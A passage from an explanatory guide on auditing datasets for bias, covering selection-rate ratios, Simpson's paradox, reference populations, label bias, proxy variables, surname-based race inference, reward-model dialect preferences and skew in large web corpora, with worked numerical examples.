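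The opinion does not change Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC had planned to rescind its version of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but it does not seem to have issued the final rule. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC as saying that other agencies could keep applying their versions. The ratio is still as useful for describing a dataset as it was before, but a developer should not count on a ratio of 0.8 for legal protection.

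### When the overall rates mislead

Suppose a college wants to train an admissions model on 2,000 past decisions. (The figures are invented.)

| | Department X | Department Y | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 of 800 accepted (60%) | 40 of 200 accepted (20%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |
| Group B | 130 of 200 accepted (65%) | 200 of 800 accepted (25%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

The overall ratio is 0.63, well under four fifths, and z is 8.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But B has the higher rate in both departments. This is Simpson's paradox, which SP 1270 suggests looking for. It happens here because most of B applied to Y, which accepts few people from either group. If both groups had split their applications evenly between the departments and kept the same acceptance rates, A's overall rate would have been 40% and B's 45%.

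An assessor may conclude that A's overall lead comes from which departments people applied to, since neither department accepted A at a higher rate. This doesn't show that the college favours B, because the gaps within departments are only 5 points (z = 1.3 in X and 1.5 in Y) and could easily be due to chance.

She also can't conclude that the college treats B fairly. B's applicants may have been stronger and deserved a bigger lead. A school counsellor may have steered them towards Y, or the college may have given Y fewer places because of who tends to apply there. The table doesn't contain the information needed to check these possibilities.

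Splitting the data further can also hide discrimination. If a company refuses to promote women, men's and women's pay could look equal within each job grade, because the discrimination affects who is in each grade. The assessor has to decide whether the column she splits on is a legitimate reason for the difference or a product of discrimination. The causal graphs that SP 1270 recommends can make that decision explicit, but someone still has to judge what causes what.

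The columns the developer keeps determine what a model would learn from the college's table. A model that receives both the department and the group can learn all four rates, and would rate B slightly higher than A in each department. If the developer deletes the department column, the model can learn only that the college accepted 52% of A and 33% of B, and it will rate B lower. Deleting the group column as well may not help if another column acts as a proxy for it.

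### Residents, applicants or qualified applicants

Changing the reference population can also reverse the conclusion about whether a dataset is balanced. A hypothetical engineering firm has made 400 hires, 60 of them (15%) from group B. It had 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 met its stated requirements.

| Reference population | B's share of it | Representation ratio of the hires |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the region | 30% | 0.50 |
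| All applicants | 20% | 0.75 |
| Applicants who met the requirements | 15% | 1.00 |

The outcome rates change in the same way. The firm hired 60 of the 400 applicants from B (15%) and 340 of the 1,600 from A (21%), a ratio of 0.71. Among those who met the requirements, it hired 60 of 150 from B and 340 of 850 from A, or 40% of each group. All of these calculations are correct, so an assessor who counts every applicant could report a serious skew, while one who counts only those who met the requirements could report none.

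The choice of reference group should depend on what the model is for. If the firm wants to rank future applicants, applicants are the natural reference because the model will score them. The firm should then probably train the model on the applicants it rejected as well as those it hired. If the model will be used to decide where to advertise jobs, residents, or residents with suitable training, would be a better reference than applicants, who are only the people the old advertising reached.

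Counting only qualified applicants makes sense if the job needs those qualifications. In the Duke Power case, comparing only people who had finished high school would have hidden the effect that the workers complained about. Counting all applicants can also mislead. If B's members know that a firm seldom hires them, perhaps only the strongest will apply, and a hiring rate equal to A's would then hide that the firm holds them to a higher standard.

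Courts have also struggled to choose which population to use for comparison. Watkins and Chen give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whose numbers one could compare with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some cases failed because the plaintiffs had chosen too broad a population. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the particular hiring practice that caused the disparity.

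An assessor doesn't have to meet a court's standard, but unless she chooses a reference population before calculating anything, she can too easily try all three and report the one that gives the most favourable result.

### Small groups and missing records

NIST wants assessors to examine intersecting groups. The EEOC told employers that they didn't need to, because a procedure with no adverse impact on any race or either sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But it can. If an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and hires 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women, the hiring rates for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants are all 40%, yet Black women are hired at only three fifths the rate of Black men.

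The difficulty is that intersecting groups soon run out of people. A rate p measured on n people has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

√[p(1 − p)/n].

If a minority makes up 5% of the people in a table of 2,000 rows, half of them are women, and a fifth of those women are over 50, the table includes ten women over 50 from that minority. With an acceptance rate of 30%, the standard error for this group is 14 percentage points, so the 95% margin is very roughly 28 points either way. The data are compatible with almost no discrimination or a great deal of it. To reduce the standard error to 2 points, the assessor would need 525 such women, or about 105,000 rows at the same proportions.

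Checking many small groups also produces false alarms. Forty comparisons at the usual 5% cut-off will yield about two significant results on average, even if every group has the same underlying chance. The EEOC limits the problem by asking for yearly calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the relevant workforce or labour force, but this leaves out the smallest groups. The Guidelines offer a better option of combining evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. If that isn't possible, the assessor should give the rate with its margin of error and say that the result is inconclusive, because a non-significant result for ten people is weak evidence that no disparity exists.

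Missing group records can make the result inconclusive even in a large table. Suppose a lender approved 200 of 400 applicants recorded as A and 90 of 200 recorded as B. The rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants left the group question blank, and the lender approved 20 of them. If those 20 all belonged to A and the 80 rejected all belonged to B, the true rates would be 52% and 32%, a ratio of 0.61. If the 20 belonged to B and the 80 to A, B would have the higher rate, 50% against 42%. Deleting the 100 incomplete rows would give a ratio of 0.9, but it assumes that people who skip the question are like everyone else in their group. The 20% approval rate among these applicants shows that they clearly differ from the others in some way.

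Calculating both extremes at least shows how much the result depends on the missing answers. Developers often estimate people's groups instead, which introduces its own errors.

To discourage gaps in the records, the US Code of Federal Regulations lets agencies infer that an employer's selection process had an adverse impact if the employer kept no data on adverse impact and employs fewer of a group than the labour market would suggest. However, Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in December to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. Those reports covered employees rather than applicants, so an employer can still calculate its own selection rates, but assessors may lose a useful source of reference figures.

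### Resampling and reweighting

A developer who finds a skew can try to correct it before training. Resampling repeats rows from groups that are too small, or drops rows from groups that are too large. Reweighting keeps every row once but multiplies its contribution to the error that training minimises by a weight. To match a reference population, each group's weight is 1 divided by its representation ratio. The rural loan applicants, with a ratio of 0.4, would get a weight of 2.5, and everyone else would get 0.87. The 800 rural rows would then count as 2,000 and the other 9,200 as 8,000.

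Neither method adds information. If ten women's rows are made to count as a hundred, the margin of error on the women's acceptance rate is as wide as before.

Developers can also use weights to even out outcomes. A common method takes the number of people expected in each combination of group and outcome, if the two were unrelated, and divides it by the actual number to get the weight for each person in that combination. The college accepted 42.5% of all applicants, so the expected number accepted from each group is 425. The 330 accepted members of B each get a weight of 425/330 = 1.29, and the 520 accepted members of A get 0.82. The rejected members get 0.86 in B and 1.20 in A. After weighting, both groups have an acceptance rate of 42.5%.

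However, this makes the differences within departments much worse. The gap between A and B was 5 points in each department before weighting. The weighted rates are 51% for A and 74% for B in X, and 15% and 33% in Y. A model given the department as an input would learn to favour B heavily because the developer corrected a misleading ratio. Calculating the weights separately for each department would avoid this.

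Changing how common an outcome is in the training data also distorts the probabilities a model gives. If 10% of borrowers default and the developer resamples the data so that half do, a model that fits the new data well will give a 50% risk to a borrower whose real risk is 10%. The ranking of borrowers by risk may not change, but a bank that sets interest rates from the predictions would overcharge nearly everyone unless it corrected them for the resampling.

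Whether rebalancing improves a model's decisions depends partly on the model. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that weights affected neural networks early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. A flexible network eventually fits almost every row, and multiplying an error close to zero by 2.5 makes little difference. Some techniques that limit how closely a network fits its data restored part of the effect.

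In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported more encouraging results. They found that dropping or reweighting examples raised accuracy for the worst-served group about as much as more complicated methods did. They tested on images and text rather than hiring or loan tables, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, rebalancing takes little effort and seems worth trying first, particularly when a group's rows are accurate but too few. It won't fix wrong labels, such as the biased ratings in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

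US employers that weight records by race also face a legal risk. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Reweighting old records is different from cancelling someone's promotion, but a lawyer challenging the practice would probably compare the two.

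### What the open-source toolkits compute

Free software can do most of this arithmetic. AI Fairness 360, which IBM started, calculates the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and can also weight records by group and outcome. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, calculates rates for any number of groups, including intersecting ones, and can divide the lowest rate by the highest.

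AI Fairness 360 calls its ratio "disparate impact". Watkins and Chen object to this use of the term in fairness research and software because it gives the name of a whole legal process to one rule of thumb. The definition they criticise also differs from the Guidelines. It counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as disparate impact, which the EEOC does not, divides by the majority's rate even if another group has a higher one, and makes no exception for small numbers.

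Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who train a model to hit the target. A company could raise its ratio by accepting more members of B at random, without getting better at recognising the good candidates among them. Raghavan and Kim want developers to combine the ratio with other tests, since before a model goes into use, a developer has information that a court won't have afterwards.

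The toolkits also leave the harder choices to the user. They don't supply a reference population, so the user has to find the figures for a representation ratio elsewhere. Both would report a ratio of 0.63 if given only the group and outcome columns of the college's table. Fairlearn can repeat the comparison within each department, but the user has to request it.

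## Testing labels and proxy variables

A model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset with the right share of every group if the labels are biased, as the ratings of women are in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. An assessor can't find this error by counting, because her counts would use the same labels. She needs independent evidence of what the labels should have been.

### Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

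The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm turned each patient's insurance claims from one year into a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

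The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outsiders seldom get. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. If R is the score and H is a measure of illness, an unbiased algorithm should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

which means that patients with equal scores are equally sick on average. They were not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

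When Obermeyer and colleagues ran the same comparison on cost, the gap almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted spending, as its developers had trained it to do. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, possibly because of transport problems, distrust of doctors or the way doctors treated them. An assessor who had only checked the predictions against the recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

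The paper gives two estimates of how a correction would change the selection. The larger one, which appears in the abstract, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation never moved sick White patients from below the threshold to above it, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would select.

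For the second estimate, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they learned to predict.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
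| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This is strong evidence that the label caused the bias, because nothing else changed. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

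### Checking labels against a second measure

The same test works wherever someone has recorded a better measure of what the label stands for. For a hiring model trained on supervisors' ratings, the second measure could be sales figures or scores on anonymized work samples. The assessor groups people by their rating and compares the second measure within each level. If women rated 3 out of 5 sell more than men rated 3 out of 5, the ratings probably undervalue women.

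The second measure can have the same fault as the first. A doctor has to diagnose a chronic condition before anyone can count it, so patients who see doctors less often will tend to have too few on record. Blood tests are better because they don't depend on a doctor's opinion, but results exist only for patients who were tested. In the health algorithm's case, these faults would probably have led the researchers to underestimate the gap.

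A later method estimates how differently a model would learn from each group's data under each label, so labels can be compared before anyone trains the final model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied it to the same choice between cost and illness. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on the method's scale when the label was total cost, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed with every label. The method can also only compare labels that someone has already proposed.

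### Labelling the same text again

Often there is no second measure to check the labels against, such as when they record whether a tweet is offensive. A researcher can then ask new people to label the same tweets under different conditions.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested the labels in two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that many developers had used to train abuse detectors. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

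A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, against 9% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94% against 88%, so comparing accuracy alone would have given the opposite impression.

The correlation could have come from the tweets themselves, since the smaller collection began with a search for hate speech terms. To test this, the researchers had separate groups of workers relabel 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text labelled tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% for workers who were also told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same in each case, so some of the offensive labels must have come from what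 workers assumed about the author.

This doesn't establish which labels were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the original problem extended beyond these collections. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes another experiment from 2019, in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers flagged African American English more often.

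Language models now do much of this labelling, and they have a similar problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of short texts with the same content in the two dialects. Eighteen rated the African American version as more toxic, with an average difference of 9 percentage points in how often they labelled a text toxic. All 19 rated it as less professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. Professionalism is arguably in part a matter of convention, so the models may have been reporting how employers would often react. That explanation is much weaker for toxicity, or for intelligence, on which 16 models rated the African American version lower.

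When Törnberg indicated race by name instead of dialect, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. He suggests that developers may have overcorrected for the kind of bias auditors most often look for. An assessor who tested only names would have missed the penalty for dialect.

### Agreement between annotators

Assessors often check labels by measuring how often annotators agree, but raw agreement can be misleading. If two people each mark 10% of comments as toxic completely at random, they will agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

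κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If the two people agreed on 91% of comments, kappa would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Cohen's version is for two annotators, and similar statistics handle more.

In the tweet experiment, workers agreed 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone and 74% of the time about whether it offended them personally. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were further apart, at 0.48 and 0.30. Most people said that most tweets did not offend them, so they would often have agreed on the second question by chance.

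A high kappa does not rule out label bias, because two supervisors who both mark women down will agree closely. A low kappa may come from careless work, unclear instructions or a question on which reasonable people differ. Kappa is mainly a test for noise, so to look for bias an assessor needs to know who disagrees with whom.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). Beliefs made more difference than race: the higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts, with a correlation of −0.51. More conservative participants also tended to rate African American English as more toxic.

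A developer who balanced the annotators by race but not by outlook could still get quite skewed labels. Recording annotators' politics would raise privacy problems, and it isn't obvious what mix of beliefs a developer should aim for.

Annotator groups don't always disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of which action was preferable in various scenarios, and the results were consistent across nationality, age and gender. Comparing annotators by group is probably most useful for subjects where groups are known to differ, such as offensive speech.

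### Why deleting the group column is not enough

The health algorithm's developers had left race out of its inputs. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and object that most of the remaining data carry traces of the same history.

Suppose that loan officers approved 70% of group A and 50% of equally creditworthy people in group B. In a district where 90% of applicants belong to B, the approval rate would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%. In a district where 90% belong to A, it would be 68%. A model that receives the postcode but not the group can learn these two rates. If it does, and the districts are the same size, its predicted approval rates will average 66.4% for A and 53.6% for B, reproducing 12.8 points of the original 20-point gap. Deleting the postcode may not help much if the table also includes the applicant's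 school or bank branch.

An assessor can measure how much information about the group is left:

1. Remove the group column from the inputs and make it the thing to predict. Remove the outcome column as well, since the model will not have it when it makes real decisions.
2. Train a classifier on part of the table to predict the group from the remaining columns. It should be at least as flexible as the model the developer plans to use, because a simple classifier can miss combinations of columns that a more complex one would find.
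3. Test it on the rows it has not seen, and compare the result with chance. If 900 of 1,000 people belong to A, always guessing A is right 90% of the time. A classifier that identifies 810 of the 900 and 70 of the 100 is right only 88% of the time, but the average of its success rates for the two groups is 80%, well above the 50% that guessing would get.
4. Shuffle one column at a time and test again. A large drop means that the column carries much of the signal. Overlapping columns can cover for each other, so it is worth shuffling related ones, such as postcode and branch, together.
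5. Check whether the columns that carry the signal also affect the predicted outcome, and whether they have a legitimate reason to.

The last step requires judgement. Income may help predict a person's group, but it may also help predict whether she will repay a loan, which gives a lender a good reason to use it. A low score in the third step isn't conclusive. If 1% of CVs mention a women's chess club, the phrase will hardly affect average accuracy, but it reveals the sex of nearly everyone who uses it.

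*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) applied a version of this test to nine language models. A simple classifier used the numbers inside each model as it answered a question to identify whether the question was in standard or African American English. It was right at least 99% of the time, where chance was 50%. One suspected cause was the way models split text into word fragments, which treats some dialect spellings differently. When the text was entered letter by letter, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86% for one model but stayed above 94% for the others, so most of the signal came from somewhere else. The test shows that the information is available to the model, but not that the model uses it against anyone.

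### Inferring group from surname and address

All of these tests need to know who belongs to which group, and often nobody has recorded it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Assessors then tend to use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which takes advantage of the same patterns that make deleting the column ineffective. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

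P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′).

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, P(g | r) is the share of people of race r who live in area g, and the sum runs over all races. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area has 0.01% of the country's Black population and 0.002% of its white population. A person with that surname in that area is Black with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.002), or 83%.

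The formula assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. The formula's inputs are also flawed. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the US census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their less common names.

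*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records. Assigning people to the wrong group tends to shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If a fifth of those labelled Black are white, and a twentieth of those labelled white are Black, the measured rates will be 59% and 44%, a gap of 15 points instead of the true 20.

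However, the errors are not random, and they can also make the measured gap larger. BISG often misclassifies members of minorities in affluent areas as white, so the Black applicants it identifies correctly are poorer than Black applicants in general. Xin and colleagues found that estimates of disparities in car insurance prices could be too small or too large, and *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which such errors biased the gap in approvals by up to 43%.

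An assessor who has to use BISG should at least report a range of gaps consistent with the data. If the law allows it, asking a random sample of people directly would be better.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

For chatbots, some of the most important labels are ratings. In a common form of post-training, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices by scoring answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

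A mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the chatbot. The usual formula gives the probability that raters prefer answer a to answer b as

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rₐ − r_b))),

where rₐ and r_b are the reward model's scores. Suppose that, when two answers differ only in dialect, raters choose the one in standard English 60% of the time. The scores will then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. As Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain, training on rewards aims to multiply the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where β sets how strongly the training pursues the reward. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer and β is 5, the odds become 1.5⁵ to 1, and it uses standard English 88% of the time.

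It therefore matters who the raters are and what the developer tells them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported in 2022 that it hired about 40 contractors. It told them to put helpfulness first when they rated training examples, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater could follow both instructions correctly and rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so anyone judging whether the ratings are biased needs to know the instructions. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.45 for a choice between two answers.

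Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) note in *Rejected Dialects* that there is little public information about the raters for most reward datasets. They tested reward models instead, using software to rewrite 1,843 benchmark examples in African American English. All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often on the rewritten examples, by 4 percentage points on average, and gave the rewritten answers lower scores.

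This may partly be a reaction to clumsy rewriting. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, 11 of the 17 models leaned towards the African American version. That comparison is weakened by the fact that the texts were not answers to any question.

Elle tested ten reward models in 2026 and also got mixed results. Eight had a statistically significant preference between dialects, but the effects were small and the direction changed with the task. On average the models favoured standard English in algorithm problems and African American English in logic and planning. An overall average would have hidden much of this. Chatbots may be more consistent. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred standard English when continuing a sentence that began in African American English.

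*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics and found that the models matched several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a particular group's view did not fully solve these problems.

Some of a reward model's bias may come from the language model it was built on rather than from the raters. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical ratings but started from two different language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. Training on about 100,000 comparisons removed most of this gap, but reward models built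 on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. A developer could therefore collect balanced ratings and still get a reward model with preferences that none of the raters expressed.

Developers also use language models as raters, which is cheaper than hiring people. If they used the models Törnberg tested, the penalty for dialect could enter the training data without any human rater. The goblins in the answers of OpenAI's models had a similar origin, a reward that happened to favour answers with creatures in them.

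Matched pairs can detect some of these preferences before training. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tested image reward models this way, with pictures of people who differed in gender and ethnicity but were doing the same thing, such as baking. A developer can do the same with text, and can also have a second group of raters redo a sample of the human ratings under the same instructions. Outsiders can run the matched-pair test on any reward model they can download, but to repeat the human ratings they need the original ratings and instructions, which companies seldom publish.

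## Measuring skew in large collections of text and images

A table of loan decisions can include each applicant's group, but a web page usually comes with an address and some text and no information about its author. In *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues counted 30.9 billion such pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections that developers use for pretraining. An assessor of a collection like this has to infer the groups before counting them, and errors in that inference usually matter more than sample size.

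### Sampling and counting sources

A fairly small random sample is enough to estimate most proportions. If the collection is too large to hold in memory, the assessor can use reservoir sampling. To sample 200,000 documents, she keeps the first 200,000 and goes through the rest in order. The document in position i enters the sample with probability 200,000/i, replacing a randomly chosen document already in it. Every document has the same chance of being in the final sample. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used this method to draw 200,000 to 500,000 documents from most of the training sets it studied.

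In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images that developers have used to train image generators. The sample was 0.02% of the collection but yielded 79,902 usable faces. Even for the smaller, English-language part, the margin of error on any proportion was at most 0.51 percentage points.

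That margin covers only sampling error. LAION distributes links rather than images, and the researchers could retrieve just 46% of the images they tried to download. If the missing images differed from the rest, the results could be off by much more than half a point. The results also describe the images that were still online, which may differ from those a developer downloaded years earlier.

The simplest approach is to count items by source. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a filtered collection of 156 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from an April 2019 web crawl. To their surprise, its largest single source was Google's patent archive. But Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that no website supplied as much as 0.05% of C4, so the patents probably matter less than their rank suggests. By contrast,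 one image server belonging to the shopping platform Shopify supplied about 6% of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B.

Dodge and colleagues also looked up the location of the servers behind 175,000 C4 pages. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, or about 27 pages in the sample, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to an author's. A Nigerian newspaper may well rent space in an American data centre, so the true share of Nigerian writing is probably higher, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

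Language is easier to detect than nationality, at least for widely used languages. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite figures of about 93% English for GPT-3's training data and 90% for Llama 2's, while English makes up roughly 50–60% of the web. The share of English in GPT-3's data was therefore about 1.7 times its share of the web. It was nearer five times the share of the world's people who speak English, which is roughly a fifth.

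### Searching the whole collection

Sampling is a poor way to find rare content. A phrase that occurs once in ten million documents will probably not turn up in a sample of 200,000. The assessor needs an index of the whole collection to find it.

Elazar and colleagues built a search tool and a counting tool and applied them to ten collections totalling more than 35 terabytes. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. The counting tool divides a collection among many processors and adds up their totals. When there are too many different phrases to store, it stores a short code for each instead. Two phrases can occasionally share a code, which makes the counts slightly less accurate.

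A newer tool, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), counts any string of characters in a collection by searching a compressed index of the text. It builds this index 18 times as fast as the best earlier software, with less than a third of the memory. Outsiders can therefore check an open collection without a very large computer.

However, exact search matches text regardless of its meaning. Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers by their format and checked 100 matches by hand in each collection. In C4, 92% of the matches were phone numbers, but in LAION-2B-en only 7% were, possibly because image captions contain many product codes. Their estimates of toxic language also depended on the method. The lowest share of toxic documents in any collection was 1% when measured with a classifier and 0.01% with a word list.

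Nayeem and Rafiei avoided some of these difficulties by counting differences visible in the text. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in "-ize" and "-ise". For each pair, they divided the count of the American form by the combined count of both forms. American spellings made up 75% of the total in C4, 73% in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. American forms also led in all six pretraining collections and all 21 post-training datasets they examined. Their share in the post-training datasets ranged from 65% to 90%.

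This is strong evidence of a difference, but equal shares are not obviously the right standard. The United States has about five times the population of the United Kingdom, so 75% might seem low if those were the only two countries. It looks high when we include the many people in India, Nigeria and Australia who also learn mainly British conventions. A developer whose customers are nearly all American may reasonably accept the skew.

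### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

An assessor can't reliably identify most of what she wants to know, such as a document's topic or political stance, by searching for particular words. She therefore needs a classifier and a measure of how often it is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other documents that it does not flag.

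Suppose a classifier for documents about disability has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 9% of a collection. The flagged documents include true cases and false alarms, so if π is the true share,

0.09 = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π).

Solving this gives π = 0.04/0.75, or about 5.3%. The general formula, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way, is

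π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For every 100,000 documents, the numbers are roughly:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About disability | 4,267 | 1,066 | 5,333 |
| About something else | 4,733 | 89,934 | 94,667 |
| Total | 9,000 | 91,000 | 100,000 |

Only 47% of the flagged documents are about disability. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for it. The correction fixes the total but does not identify which documents were misclassified. If the assessor then studies how the flagged documents portray disabled people, more than half of her material will be about something else.

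She also has to estimate the error rates, usually from hand-labelled documents. If she estimated the 95% specificity from 200 documents, the real figure could easily be anywhere from 92% to 98%, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 1.4% to 9.0%. With 2,000 documents, the range for the corrected share would narrow to about 4.1–6.6%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* covers methods for calculating such ranges, but most of them treat the error rates as known, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

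One way to include this uncertainty is to repeat the calculation many times with slightly different error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a language model that judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On a hand-labelled set, the model had caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. The researchers drew new error rates consistent with those counts 10,000 times and corrected the total each time. They still had to assume that the model was equally accurate on pairs of comments by two humans, because the hand-labelled set contained no such pairs.

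Rare categories are even harder to measure. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that when only about one document in a thousand is a true case, the correction becomes unreliable unless specificity is almost perfect. In a million documents with 1,000 true cases, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 800 of them and 9,990 other documents. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated specificity would move the corrected share by about 0.13 points, which is more than the true share of 0.1%. In such cases, it is probably better for people to check a random sample of the flagged documents and then look for missed cases among the unflagged documents.

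*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) argues that publishing a classifier's accuracy scores does little to protect against such errors. In its simulations, however, even a fairly poor, biased classifier could be useful when researchers corrected the results using suitable human labels. NIST asks for "measurement error models" under MS-2.13-001, and the formula above is about the simplest one an assessor could use.

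### Counting people in images

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran two face classifiers on the same LAION-5B images. The estimated male share was 57–61% with FairFace and above 70% with DeepFace. The estimates differed by at least nine points, while the sampling error was about half a point.

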